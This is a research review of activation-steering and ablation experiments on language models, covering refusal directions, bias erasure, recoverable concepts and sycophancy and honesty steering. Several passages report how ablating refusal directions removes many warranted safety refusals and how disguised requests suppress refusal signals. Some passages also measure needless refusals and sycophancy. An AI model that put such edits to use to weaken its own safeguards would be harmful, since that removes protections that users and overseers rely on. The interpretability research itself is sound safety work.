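*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included needless refusals and refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

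The researchers added each direction on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unedited model wrongly answered half of the harmful requests and wrongly refused half of the harmless ones. Most of the directions raised the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests above 90%. Overall accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, so the models began refusing about as many harmless requests as harmful ones.

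The researchers report much the same trade-off at lower strengths, where differences between directions are easier to see than when a model refuses almost everything. Results varied more when they steered with directions built from sparse autoencoder latents. One direction made Gemma refuse 97% of harmful requests and 86% of harmless ones. Another made Llama 3 8B refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones, which is worse than refusing at random.

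The differences were much larger under ablation. On a shared set of harmful requests that the models normally refused, ablating the direction for a single kind of refusal removed 0% to 14% of refusals in Gemma, 14% to 39% in Llama and 1% to 74% in Qwen-7B. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87%. This pattern would be expected if each direction could trigger refusal on its own, since ablating one would leave the other ten working. The result for the mixed direction suggests that the different kinds of refusal also share some mechanism, and the researchers found a core of latents common to many of them.

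The direction fitted to needless refusals matters most here, because an engineer who wanted fewer of them would naturally ablate it. Ablating it removed 4% of warranted refusals in Gemma, 33% in Llama and 74% in Qwen, so the same fix could be fairly safe in one model and very unsafe in another. The Gemma figure is reassuring only if the ablation also reduced needless refusals, which this test did not measure. The results also depend heavily on the test prompts. Ablating a direction fitted to unsafe requests removed most safety refusals when each category was tested separately, but only 2% to 14% on the shared set.

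### Refusing because of an instruction

A prompt can also push a model toward needless refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as comparing nuclear fission with fusion. This is close to a behavior reversal, since a disguised harmful request pushes the model toward compliance instead.

When models weren't instructed to refuse everything, one direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. Adding it induced refusal and ablating it suppressed refusal, and using up to five directions helped little. Ablating the same directions had little effect when the models were instructed to refuse everything. The researchers then fitted new directions by comparing refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions, but even five of these didn't give reliable control. Ablating them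 was ineffective in Llama, and in Qwen it changed some refusals but made many answers incoherent.

A model that refuses because of an instruction may be using its general ability to follow instructions, and there is no reason to expect an edit to safety refusals to affect that ability. The tests used only 50 prompts per setting, but they are direct evidence that one source of needless refusal is largely separate from the direction that controls safety refusals.

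### What ablation leaves in place

Even for harmful requests, ablating the refusal direction doesn't work equally well in every model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), it reduced refusal from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy on 48 moral judgments also fell from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions left it at about 75%. The refusal direction in Llama seems to overlap with information the model uses to judge right and wrong.

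A more limited ablation of OLMo's refusal direction increased refusal. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model refused 62 before the edit and 78 after. It newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17. Ablating five random directions changed none of its decisions. This increase may be because ablation raises some positions along a direction and lowers others.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether refusal responds equally to gaining and losing harmful content, by swapping activations between matched requests. In Llama, adding harmful content clearly strengthened the signal for refusal (by 0.142), but removing it had almost no effect (−0.014, with a confidence interval that included zero). To compare the two, the study used

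A = (|effect of adding| − |effect of removing|) / (|effect of adding| + |effect of removing|),

which is 0 if the effects are equally large and 1 if only adding has an effect. A was 0.82 where Reblitz-Richardson first measured it. Earlier in the network, it was −0.28, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.03, so removing harmful content had at least as much effect as adding it.

Llama's refusal was probably already determined by the later point, so an edit can look one-sided only because it comes too late. The swaps changed the user's request, which should affect refusal, so they did not test how the model responds to undue pressure.

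A drop in refusals also doesn't have to mean more compliance. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied how Gemma-2-9B-IT responds when users ask about the model itself, for example by requesting its system prompt. They zeroed sparse autoencoder latents associated with such questions. A classifier that looked for typical refusal phrases found that refusals fell from 100% to 35%. An AI judge, which separated outright refusals from evasive answers, saw a much smaller change:

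| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Most of the lost refusals became deflections, and the judge's average compliance rating barely rose. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were at most 20 prompts, but relying on the phrase classifier alone would have greatly overstated the effect.

The same study found that adding a direction can change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-request direction while the model processed questions about itself. The model still refused in most cases but began to talk about danger and illegality, with such words rising from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding the direction for questions about the model while it processed harmful requests had a much smaller effect, raising phrases such as "as an AI"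 from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues' comparison of harmful with harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the models refuse most of the harmful requests and answer most of the harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by also including harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

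Activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Harmless requests that the model refused therefore resembled other harmless requests at the earlier position, but resembled harmful requests that it refused at the later one. The model seems to have represented these requests as harmless but refused them anyway.

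Adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two directions, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

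The "No" is hard to interpret. A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong summary pointed out that answering "No" to this question isn't a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work by promoting words associated with refusing, depending on the context. If it promotes the word "No", it could hide a change in the model's judgment. The result for the harmfulness direction avoids this problem but has not held up equally well in every model. Reblitz-Richardson found that a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect of 23% disappeared in a stricter test against random directions.

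If the two signals are separate, an edit that lowers the harmfulness signal should have little effect on needless refusals, because the model already represents the refused requests as harmless. Lowering the refusal signal should reduce needless refusals, but it would also weaken warranted ones. A better edit would lower the refusal signal only when the harmfulness signal is low.

Making refusal follow harmfulness could correct wrongful compliance as well as wrongful refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that some disguised harmful requests suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. An edit could raise the refusal signal in those cases, but it would fail when the disguise also suppresses the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) applies a similar idea through fine-tuning, by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss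 of general ability.

Harmfulness directions also vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do, according to Zhao and colleagues. An edit that uses a harmfulness direction estimated from examples of one type of risk might therefore miss another.

### Reducing needless refusal without losing warranted refusal

Wang, Hu and colleagues tried to separate false refusals from warranted ones. They found a false-refusal vector by comparing harmless requests that look harmful with ordinary harmless requests. When they ablated this vector in Llama 2 7B, the model answered 100% of the harmless requests that look harmful, up from 15%, but it also complied with 46% of harmful requests, up from 2%. The vector overlapped heavily with the one for warranted refusals.

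They then removed the false-refusal vector's component along the vector for warranted refusals and ablated only the remainder. This time the model answered 66% of the harmless look-alikes and 3% of the harmful requests. The remainder may represent something specific to false refusals, such as alarming words in a harmless question. If so, ablating it removes a trigger for refusal and leaves the ability to refuse mostly intact.

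The researchers tested this version on five models, using a separate set of 100 harmful requests:

| Model | Look-alikes answered, before | Look-alikes answered, after | Harmful requests answered, before | Harmful requests answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 74% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 48% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 66% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 27% | 2% | 4% |
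| Llama 2 70B | 5% | 31% | 5% | 5% |

The increases in harmful compliance amount to at most two requests, so they could be due to chance. The gains on look-alikes are large, but the look-alikes came from the same benchmark as the examples used to fit the vector. On another benchmark, OKTest, the changes ranged from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 6.

This edit is selective because it reduces one fault with little effect on the other, but selectivity is a weaker property than sign symmetry. The edit did not make the models noticeably better at refusing harmful requests, and Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test it against prompts designed to suppress refusal. Selectivity may not carry over to other kinds of model. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), steering language models that accept audio reduced needless refusals somewhat but could also make the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

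Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, started from the other fault. They took a vector that makes models refuse more and adjusted it to cause fewer needless refusals. On harmful prompts, the adjusted vector v should have the same effect at a later layer as the original vector r. On harmless prompts, it should have no effect there. The method minimizes

‖z(v) − z(r)‖² on harmful prompts + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on harmless prompts,

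where z is the activation at the later layer after adding the vector in brackets, and λ sets the balance between the goals. The adjusted vector keeps the original's length and still shifts every prompt equally where it is added. It can be selective only because the layers in between respond differently to the same shift on different prompts.

| Model | Edit | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered in full | Harmless requests refused outright |
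|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 32.5% | 56.3% | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original vector | 14.1% | 38.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adjusted vector | 27.5% | 61.3% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 25.3% | 43.7% | 43.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original vector | 15.3% | 39.0% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adjusted vector | 20.3% | 41.0% | 45.9% |

The original vector reduced undue compliance and increased needless refusal in both models, which is the trade-off a single control would produce. In Qwen, the adjusted vector seems to avoid this trade-off. Compared with no edit, the model answered fewer harmful requests and fully answered more harmless ones. But each improvement comes from 16 prompts out of about 320, so either could be partly chance. Outright refusals of harmless requests did not fall below their original level, so the extra full answers replaced partial answers instead of refusals.

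In Llama, the adjusted vector's results were about halfway between those of the original vector and no edit on all three measures, so adding the original vector at half strength might have done just as well. A fair comparison would first set both vectors to produce the same rate of refusal on harmful requests, then count needless refusals. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares methods this way so that none can look safer merely by refusing more of everything.

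## Does erasing a direction remove both pressures?

In principle, projecting out or erasing a direction removes a displacement whichever way it points, as long as both pressures move the activation along the same line. Gender bias is a better test of this than refusal, because the same model leans toward women on some inputs and toward men on others. Refusal is a poor test because researchers mostly use ablation to make models refuse less.

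### Erasing a lean toward either gender

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Cyberey and colleagues, later published with added results on racial bias as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025). They gave eight open models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence described. Each input's score is the probability of female words minus the probability of male words, so it is positive for a female lean and negative for a male one.

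The researchers sorted their training prompts into female-leaning, male-leaning and neutral ones. They subtracted the average neutral activation from each leaning prompt's activation, then averaged the results for each gender, giving more weight to prompts with a stronger lean. They scaled both averages to length 1 and subtracted the male one from the female one. In an ordinary difference in means, the neutral average would cancel out. The weighting and scaling make this vector different, and the scaling gives both genders equal influence even if one moves activations further.

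A later version of the study replaced the scaled edit with one that moves every input to a chosen position along the gender vector. The table shows the root-mean-square score before and after this edit with the position set to 0, which is plain projection.

| Model | Before | After, difference in means | After, weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
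| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Squaring the scores removes their signs, so these figures don't directly show whether one gender kept more bias than the other, but they do limit how much either could have kept. If half the inputs lean each way, neither half can have a root-mean-square score above √2 times the overall figure. For the weighted vector in Mistral-Nemo-12B, that limit is 0.03, so projection must have removed nearly all the lean on both sides. In Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 0.45, so one gender could have kept most of its lean while the other lost all of it.

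A score near zero also means the model has lost some correct answers. Most of the original sentences stated the person's gender, and the researchers replaced the gendered terms in only half of the dataset. When a sentence still identifies the person as a woman, the model should favor "female." The edit removed such warranted leans along with the unwarranted ones, much as an edit against sycophancy can remove deserved agreement.

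Cyberey and colleagues argue that ablation with a difference-in-means vector can remove a concept in only one direction, citing Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal as evidence. But Arditi and colleagues did not show that ablation fails in the other direction, and there is no algebraic reason to expect it to fail.

The gender results suggest a different problem, with the vector or its zero point. In Qwen-7B, the difference-in-means vector placed some male-leaning inputs on the female side. Projection then subtracts a female component from those inputs, which pushes them further toward male. A better vector can fix this without changing the type of edit.

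The choice of layer may also explain some of the gap between the two vectors, because the researchers picked a layer for each vector separately. In Qwen-1.8B and Granite-3.1-8B, where both vectors came from the same layer, the two gave nearly identical results.

Erasing a direction can leave much of the score in place even when the direction tracks the score accurately. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, an input's position along the weighted vector correlated at 0.98 with its score. Yet projection removed 97% of the root-mean-square score in Mistral-Nemo and only 51% in Llama. Gender information probably also reaches Llama's output by routes that projection at one layer doesn't block.

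Deliberate overcorrection gives the clearest sign that one direction controls both female and male leanings. In the pronoun task with Qwen-1.8B, Cyberey and colleagues moved the zero point, then subtracted twice each input's position along the vector. This roughly mirrored the original scores, so female-leaning inputs became male-leaning and vice versa. Ordinary projection in the same model narrowed most of the largest gaps between the job titles given to people with feminine and masculine names, but a narrower gap doesn't show which group's answers changed.

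### Fitting an eraser on one end

All of these gender vectors came from examples of both leans. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) came closer to testing a one-sided fit in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, but they used a toy network instead of a language model. The network compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstructs them. They placed two unrelated features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions and fitted LEACE to hide whether B was present.

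An eraser fitted only on B lowered the AUROC for detecting B from 0.85 to 0.50 across 30 networks, but it also raised the average squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.044. Given how often A occurs and how large it is, a network that always output zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so the networks reconstructed A no better than that after erasure.

Samanta and colleagues count this as damage because A was a feature worth keeping. If A were the reversed pressure, an engineer would want the same result. But they imposed the opposite directions themselves, so the experiment confirms the algebra without showing that a language model represents flattery and hostility as opposite directions.

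They also trained 1,200 networks without fixing the directions. A and B ended up nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9, in 5% of networks when the two features occurred independently. The share rose to 48% when the researchers most strongly limited how often the features occurred together. Few prompts both flatter and disparage the same essay, so this result gives some reason to expect flattery and disparagement to share a line. But the limit also changed how common the features were, which may account for part of the increase.

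If both pressures lie along the same line, erasing it removes both, which is a disadvantage when only one is a fault. For example, an engineer might want to remove undue praise without weakening the grader's response to real flaws. If the two directions have a cosine of ρ, a linear edit that removes one and preserves the other must amplify some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.25 at a cosine of −0.6, 2.3 at −0.9 and 7.1 at −0.99. At −1, no linear edit can remove one and preserve the other, because they are opposite directions on the same line.

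None of these studies tests an eraser fitted on one undue pressure in a language model against the reverse pressure. The case for symmetry rests on algebra, this toy network and concepts such as gender, for which researchers labeled both sides. Because the gender prompts include a neutral group, an engineer could run the missing test by fitting an eraser on only the neutral and female-leaning prompts, then measuring its effect on the male-leaning ones.

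### What stays recoverable

An edit can treat both ends of a direction alike and still leave information about the concept in the activation. LEACE prevents only linear classifiers from detecting the concept, and Simai and colleagues tried to block nonlinear ones too. They trained an encoder to compress each activation into a code that carries no information about the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept's label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can omit that information without making the reconstruction worse.

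They tested this on short biographies, using activations from BERT, an older language model. Before erasure, a nonlinear classifier identified a person's gender with more than 99% accuracy. Afterward, accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 53.7% for always answering "male". Erasure also reduced accuracy at predicting the person's profession, from about 80.5% to 72.3%.

Even this erasure may not be complete. The researchers tested whether the codes were statistically independent of the writer's dialect in two sets of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per test, they found no dependence in any of 20 tests on either set. With 5,000, they found dependence in 13 tests on one set and 10 on the other.

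The accuracy figures also can't show whether more information leaks from one side of the concept. A classifier could reach 55% accuracy by recognizing 3% of the women and labeling everyone else male, in which case all the leakage would concern women. To check this for flattering and hostile notes, an engineer would need to compare each kind with prompts that have no note, which a two-class dataset doesn't allow.

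Simai and colleagues report one result separately for each side. Giving the decoder the opposite label should convert an activation from one gender to the other. In three models, a classifier accepted at least 99.9% of female-to-male conversions and at least 99.4% of male-to-female conversions. This result is nearly symmetric, but the training data had labels for both genders, and the test measured activations, not behavior.

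Changing a model's behavior can also make a concept easier to detect. In Qwen2.5-7B, new classifiers told toxic prompts from harmless ones with 86.8% accuracy before steering and 100% after activation addition. If an edit moves toxic and harmless examples differently, that difference may help a classifier tell them apart.

Another edit, which matches the averages and covariances of the two classes, lowered the classifier's accuracy to 71.3%, about what the prompts' topics alone would give. But this edit is invertible, so the information was still there and the classifier had failed to find it. When the researchers reversed the edit, accuracy returned to 84.9%. If an engineer applied such an edit at an earlier layer, later layers could in principle recover the concept too.

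A feature can also disappear from a model's output while remaining in its activations. Samanta and colleagues trained their toy networks to stop outputting B while keeping the compression stage fixed. B's output fell almost to zero, and the error for A did not change. This kind of suppression would work like a one-sided cap if used against a pressure.

B was still recoverable, because training had mostly pushed its score below the threshold for producing any output. Restoring the bias that sets this threshold, a single number, raised the AUROC for detecting B from 0.505 to 0.815 across 100 networks. Using the size of B's score and ignoring its sign made the output larger, but in all 100 networks the output was larger for inputs containing only A than for inputs containing only B. Someone using a test that ignores signs could therefore mistake the reversed pressure for the return of the original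 one.

In a further experiment, the researchers let the compression stage change and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's contribution shrank to about 1% of its original size, and a linear classifier barely beat guessing. A classifier built from decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression. Adding a little noise reduced this to about 0.5, so the remaining signal was fragile. A linear classifier's failure to detect either pressure is therefore weak evidence that the pressure is gone.

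### Components that already push back

Removing a signal can also change what later components contribute. When researchers ablate one component, they often find that others restore part of the lost behavior, an effect called self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later components already counteract the ablated component in the unedited model and do so less when its contribution is smaller, so the effect is not a response to damage.

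The researchers studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the verdict. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one and varied a core neuron's activation along a scale λ. At 1, the neuron has its normal value for the statement. At −1, it has its value for the paired statement, and 0 is the midpoint. Between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the correct verdict followed a line,

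E(λ) = b + γλ,

where b is the contribution at the midpoint and γ is the slope. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope, which makes them counterweights to the core neurons. Another 16 had a positive slope and passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two new values, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

The same slope worked for true and false statements, and slopes fitted separately to each kind had a correlation of 0.83. Counterweights therefore respond similarly when an edit weakens either signal, but their values of b can differ because they also receive information about the statement by other routes.

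Suppose a counterweight adds 0.5 − 1.5λ to support for the correct verdict on true statements and 0.1 − 1.5λ on false ones. In the unedited model (λ = 1), it reduces that support by 1.0 and 1.4. If an ablation moves the core neuron to its midpoint (λ = 0), the counterweight instead increases support by 0.5 and 0.1. The ablation leaves more support for "true" than for "false", even though it removed the core neuron's signal equally in both cases. An ablation meant to remove both flattery and hostility could likewise leave one pressure stronger than the other.

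The type of ablation matters too. Setting a component to zero corresponds to

λ = 2m/Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the paired input's value minus the input's own. In the grading example, the flattered essay is at 5 and the disparaged one at −1, so m is 2. For the flattered essay, zero corresponds to λ = −0.67, which overshoots neutral and goes two thirds of the way to the hostile value. For the disparaged essay, it corresponds to λ = 0.67, so two thirds of the hostile displacement remains. A counterweight with the same slope for both would change its contribution five times as much in the first case. Replacing the activation with an average from a balanced dataset lands near the midpoint overall, but it can miss for individual pairs.

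Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task, in which the correct answer changes with the statement, so they did not test undue pressure. On a different task in GPT-2 Small, seven of ten attention heads followed the same law, and all seven opposed the ablated signal. In the four larger models, the weights partly predicted where compensation would occur. Later components tended to respond more strongly when their input weights aligned more closely with a core neuron's output, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But the alignment measure has no sign, so it can't distinguish a component that opposes a pressure from one that passes it on.

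## How can an edit be built and tested for both directions?

An engineer who expects pressure from both sides can fit an edit on examples of both, or choose a form of edit that leaves the reversed pressure unchanged. Researchers have tried both kinds of design, mainly to make steering stronger or to limit its side effects. None of these studies tested an edit fitted against one undue pressure on the opposite one, so we have to combine their results with the algebra.

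### Fitting on both pressures and finding neutral

Fitting an edit to both pressures requires examples of each. The difference between the average activations with the flattering note and with the hostile note gives a direction that leaves out what the two notes share, but the engineer can't determine from it where the activations for an essay with no note should be.

An edit can use the average activation of prompts with no note as its target, and those prompts need no labels. The midpoint between the two pressured averages is the wrong target whenever one note moves activations further than the other. For example, if flattery moves an essay's activation from 2 to 5 and hostility moves it only to 1, the midpoint is 3, and an edit that sets every essay to 3 inflates every mark.

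Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They told models to be either honest or dishonest about a past mistake, then trained a classifier to separate the two sets of responses. They used the classifier's boundary to decide which activations to edit. In Llama-3.3-70B, activations from ordinary prompts fell near or below that boundary, so the edit treated many of them as dishonest. One of the two methods they introduced then made the model worse at general tasks, though the same method did not have this effect in Qwen3.6-27B.

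An edit fitted on both pressures may work well against both, but it doesn't count as sign-symmetric because the engineer had to know about both pressures in advance.

### Acting only past a threshold

Herbster and colleagues' two methods edit a token's activation only if its position x along the honesty direction u is below the boundary m. Steer-to-target projection moves it to a chosen position s, at or near the average for honest responses:

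h′ = h + (s − x)u.

Steer-to-mirror projection reflects it across the boundary instead:

h′ = h + 2α(m − x)u,

where α = 1 gives a full reflection. Both methods leave activations above the boundary unchanged.

To counter flattery, the engineer would edit positions above a boundary. In the grading example, the boundary between neutral (2) and flattered (5) essays is at 3.5. In the table, a mildly flattering note moves the essay to 4, and an extravagant one moves it to 7.

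| Edit | No note (2) | Mild (4) | Flattering (5) | Extravagant (7) | Hostile (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To target 2, above 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Mirror, above 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| To target 2, above 3.5 or below 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The one-sided versions, like a cap, leave the hostile note's effect unchanged, but adding a second boundary covers both pressures. With the mirror, stronger flattery past the boundary produces a lower mark. Overshooting toward honesty may be harmless, but an edit to a grader needs to stop at neutral.

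On MASK, an honesty benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror. In a version of the model that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror. Both scores were well above the original model's 56.3% in that comparison. Overshooting is welcome for honesty but could be a fault for compassion. The researchers also steered models away from dismissiveness and toward compassion, but they didn't test prompts that push a model to be too compassionate.

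Acting only past a threshold reduced side effects. Adding a fixed vector lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, while the mirror method preserved them best. In long conversations, the fixed vector also made the text more repetitive than either threshold method did.

Activation capping is similar, but it moves an activation only as far as the threshold. *The Assistant Axis* set a floor at the 25th percentile of 912,000 samples, including ordinary answers and answers in character. That floor was close to the average position for the default assistant. Capping 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. Scores on four benchmarks did not fall. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same measures, so the benefit might be smaller on new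 prompts.

Thresholds also need recalibrating when the inputs change. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's activations in another language normally fall below the English floor, capping will raise them even when nothing has pushed them down. Checking where activations on unpressured prompts fall in each language would reveal this before deployment.

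### Training a vector to work both ways

Another approach trains the edit so that reversing its coefficient reverses its effect. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, call their version bi-directional preference optimization. Each training example has a question, a response r_T that shows the target behavior and a response r_O that shows the opposite. At every step, the method picks d = 1 or d = −1 at random, adds dv to the activations and adjusts v to reduce

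−log σ( dβ [ log( π(r_T | h + dv) / π(r_T | h) ) − log( π(r_O | h + dv) / π(r_O | h) ) ] ).

Here π is the probability the model gives a response, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the vector may move the model from its original behavior. The loss falls if adding v favors the target response when d is 1, or if subtracting v favors the opposite response when d is −1. It flattens out once a sign works well, so training should concentrate on whichever sign works less well, but the loss does not require the two effects to be equal.

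The result is still a fixed vector, so it makes one of the two pressures worse unless its coefficient changes with the prompt. Handling both requires a detector that identifies which pressure is present and sets the sign. Suppose the pressures have equal and opposite effects of size d, and the vector cancels the effect exactly when the sign is right. With the wrong sign, the error doubles to 2d. If the detector is right with probability p, the average squared error is 4d²(1 − p), compared with d² for no edit. The detector must therefore be right more than three quarters of the time for the edit to reduce the error, and every mistake on an unpressured prompt adds more error.

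Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trains small adjustments to a model's weight matrices instead of a vector. The training data are 800 pairs of template sentences that differ in one word, "honest" or "dishonest". Let d_ref be the difference in activations between the two versions of a pair, and let δ₊ and δ₋ be the changes in that difference at settings of +1 and −1. The main part of the loss is

cos(δ₊, d_ref) × cos(δ₋, d_ref),

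which is negative only when the two settings push opposite ways along d_ref. One added constraint requires the model's preference between the two versions to rise at one setting and fall at the other. Another limits how much the probability of each next token can change, so that the text stays coherent.

Clark tested the method on 1,360 moral dilemmas that were not used in training. On Gemma-3-1B, it scored 31.2 on a measure that rewards intended changes of answer and penalizes unintended ones, compared with 4.5 for simple prompts and 13.0 for more elaborate ones. But it also changed 47% of the answers to control questions about topics that honesty should not affect, such as arithmetic and favorite colors.

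The clearest two-way result, from OLMo-3-7B-Think, has the same weakness. The two settings moved answers about honesty by −0.2 and +0.6 on a log scale, but they also moved arithmetic answers by −0.4 and +0.6, and arbitrary preferences by −0.4 and +1.2. The edit works in both directions, but these figures don't show that it controls honesty specifically.

Training both signs together didn't guarantee equal effects either. One sign often damaged coherence sooner than the other, and across 500 runs only 8% of questions showed the same imbalance regardless of the random starting point. Much of the asymmetry came from the training run, so a single fitted edit can't show whether the model itself is asymmetric. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the method also takes about an hour per trait on a data-center GPU, while computing a difference in means takes seconds.

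### A crossed test

A direct test of sign symmetry needs three versions of each essay, one with a flattering note, one with a hostile note and one with no note. The engineer sets some essays aside for testing and fits three edits on the rest, one against flattery, one against hostility and one against both. The engineer then applies each edit, unchanged, to all three versions of the test essays. The engineer should choose an edit's layer and strength using only the pressure it was fitted on, so that the reversed pressure doesn't influence the edit before the test.

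Let e be the average difference between a pressured mark and the unedited mark without a note, and e′ the same difference after the edit. The share of the pressure's effect that the edit removes is

R = 1 − |e′| / |e|.

R is 100% if the edit restores the original mark and negative if it makes the error larger. The absolute values prevent an overshoot from counting as extra success. The transfer ratio from flattery to hostility is then

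T = R for hostile notes, edit fitted on flattery / R for hostile notes, edit fitted on hostility.

The numbers below are invented to show how this works. Both notes move the mark by 0.80 points.

| Edit | Fitted on | Error, flattering | Error, hostile | Error, no note | Removed, flattering | Removed, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.00 | | |
| Erasure | Flattering | +0.16 | −0.32 | +0.05 | 80% | 60% |
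| Erasure | Hostile | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 50% | 75% |
| Erasure | Both | +0.20 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 75% | 70% |
| Fixed vector | Flattering | +0.16 | −1.44 | −0.64 | 80% | −80% |
| Fixed vector | Hostile | +1.40 | −0.20 | +0.60 | −75% | 75% |
| Fixed vector | Both | +0.80 | −0.80 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

For erasure, the transfer ratio from flattery to hostility is 60/75 = 0.80, and in the other direction it is 50/80 = 0.63. For the fixed vector, the ratios are −1.07 and −0.94, because each version makes the reversed pressure worse. An engineer who tested only flattering notes would see an 80% improvement from either kind of edit. A ceiling fitted on flattery would have a ratio of 0, since it has no effect on hostile notes.

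The ratio can mislead without the other columns. Two edits that each remove 10% of the hostile effect have a ratio of 1, though neither is much use. If the edit fitted on hostility removes almost nothing, the ratio can be huge or change sign by chance. An edit can also have a ratio of 1 and still remove one pressure more than the other. If hostility is harder to remove, an edit fitted on flattery might remove 80% of the flattery effect and 40% of the hostile effect, and an edit fitted on hostility might also remove only 40% of the hostile effect. The flattery edit would then have transferred fully, but the grader would still mark essays with hostile notes too low.

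The test also needs many essays. If the scores were as noisy as those from Xu and colleagues' AI judge, 500 essays would give a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 1.1 around the ratio of 0.80, which is consistent with anything from half to full transfer. Halving the width of that interval would take four times as many essays, or 2,000.

### When both signs seem to reduce sycophancy

The measure of behavior can also make an edit look asymmetric when it isn't. One example comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), a study of which stage of training makes models sycophantic. The researchers found a sycophancy direction for each of three open models by contrastive activation addition, using 450 questions in which a user states an opinion and the model picks answer A or B. The sycophantic answer was A in exactly half of them.

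The researchers then steered the model on 300 new questions, also balanced between A and B. The table shows the average probability of the sycophantic answer at the strongest setting in each direction.

| Model | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 56.6% | 83.2% | 64.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 65.5% | 80.2% | 69.0% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.3% | 78.7% | 76.0% |

At face value, adding a sycophancy vector makes all three models less sycophantic. Panickssery and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 2 13B Chat.

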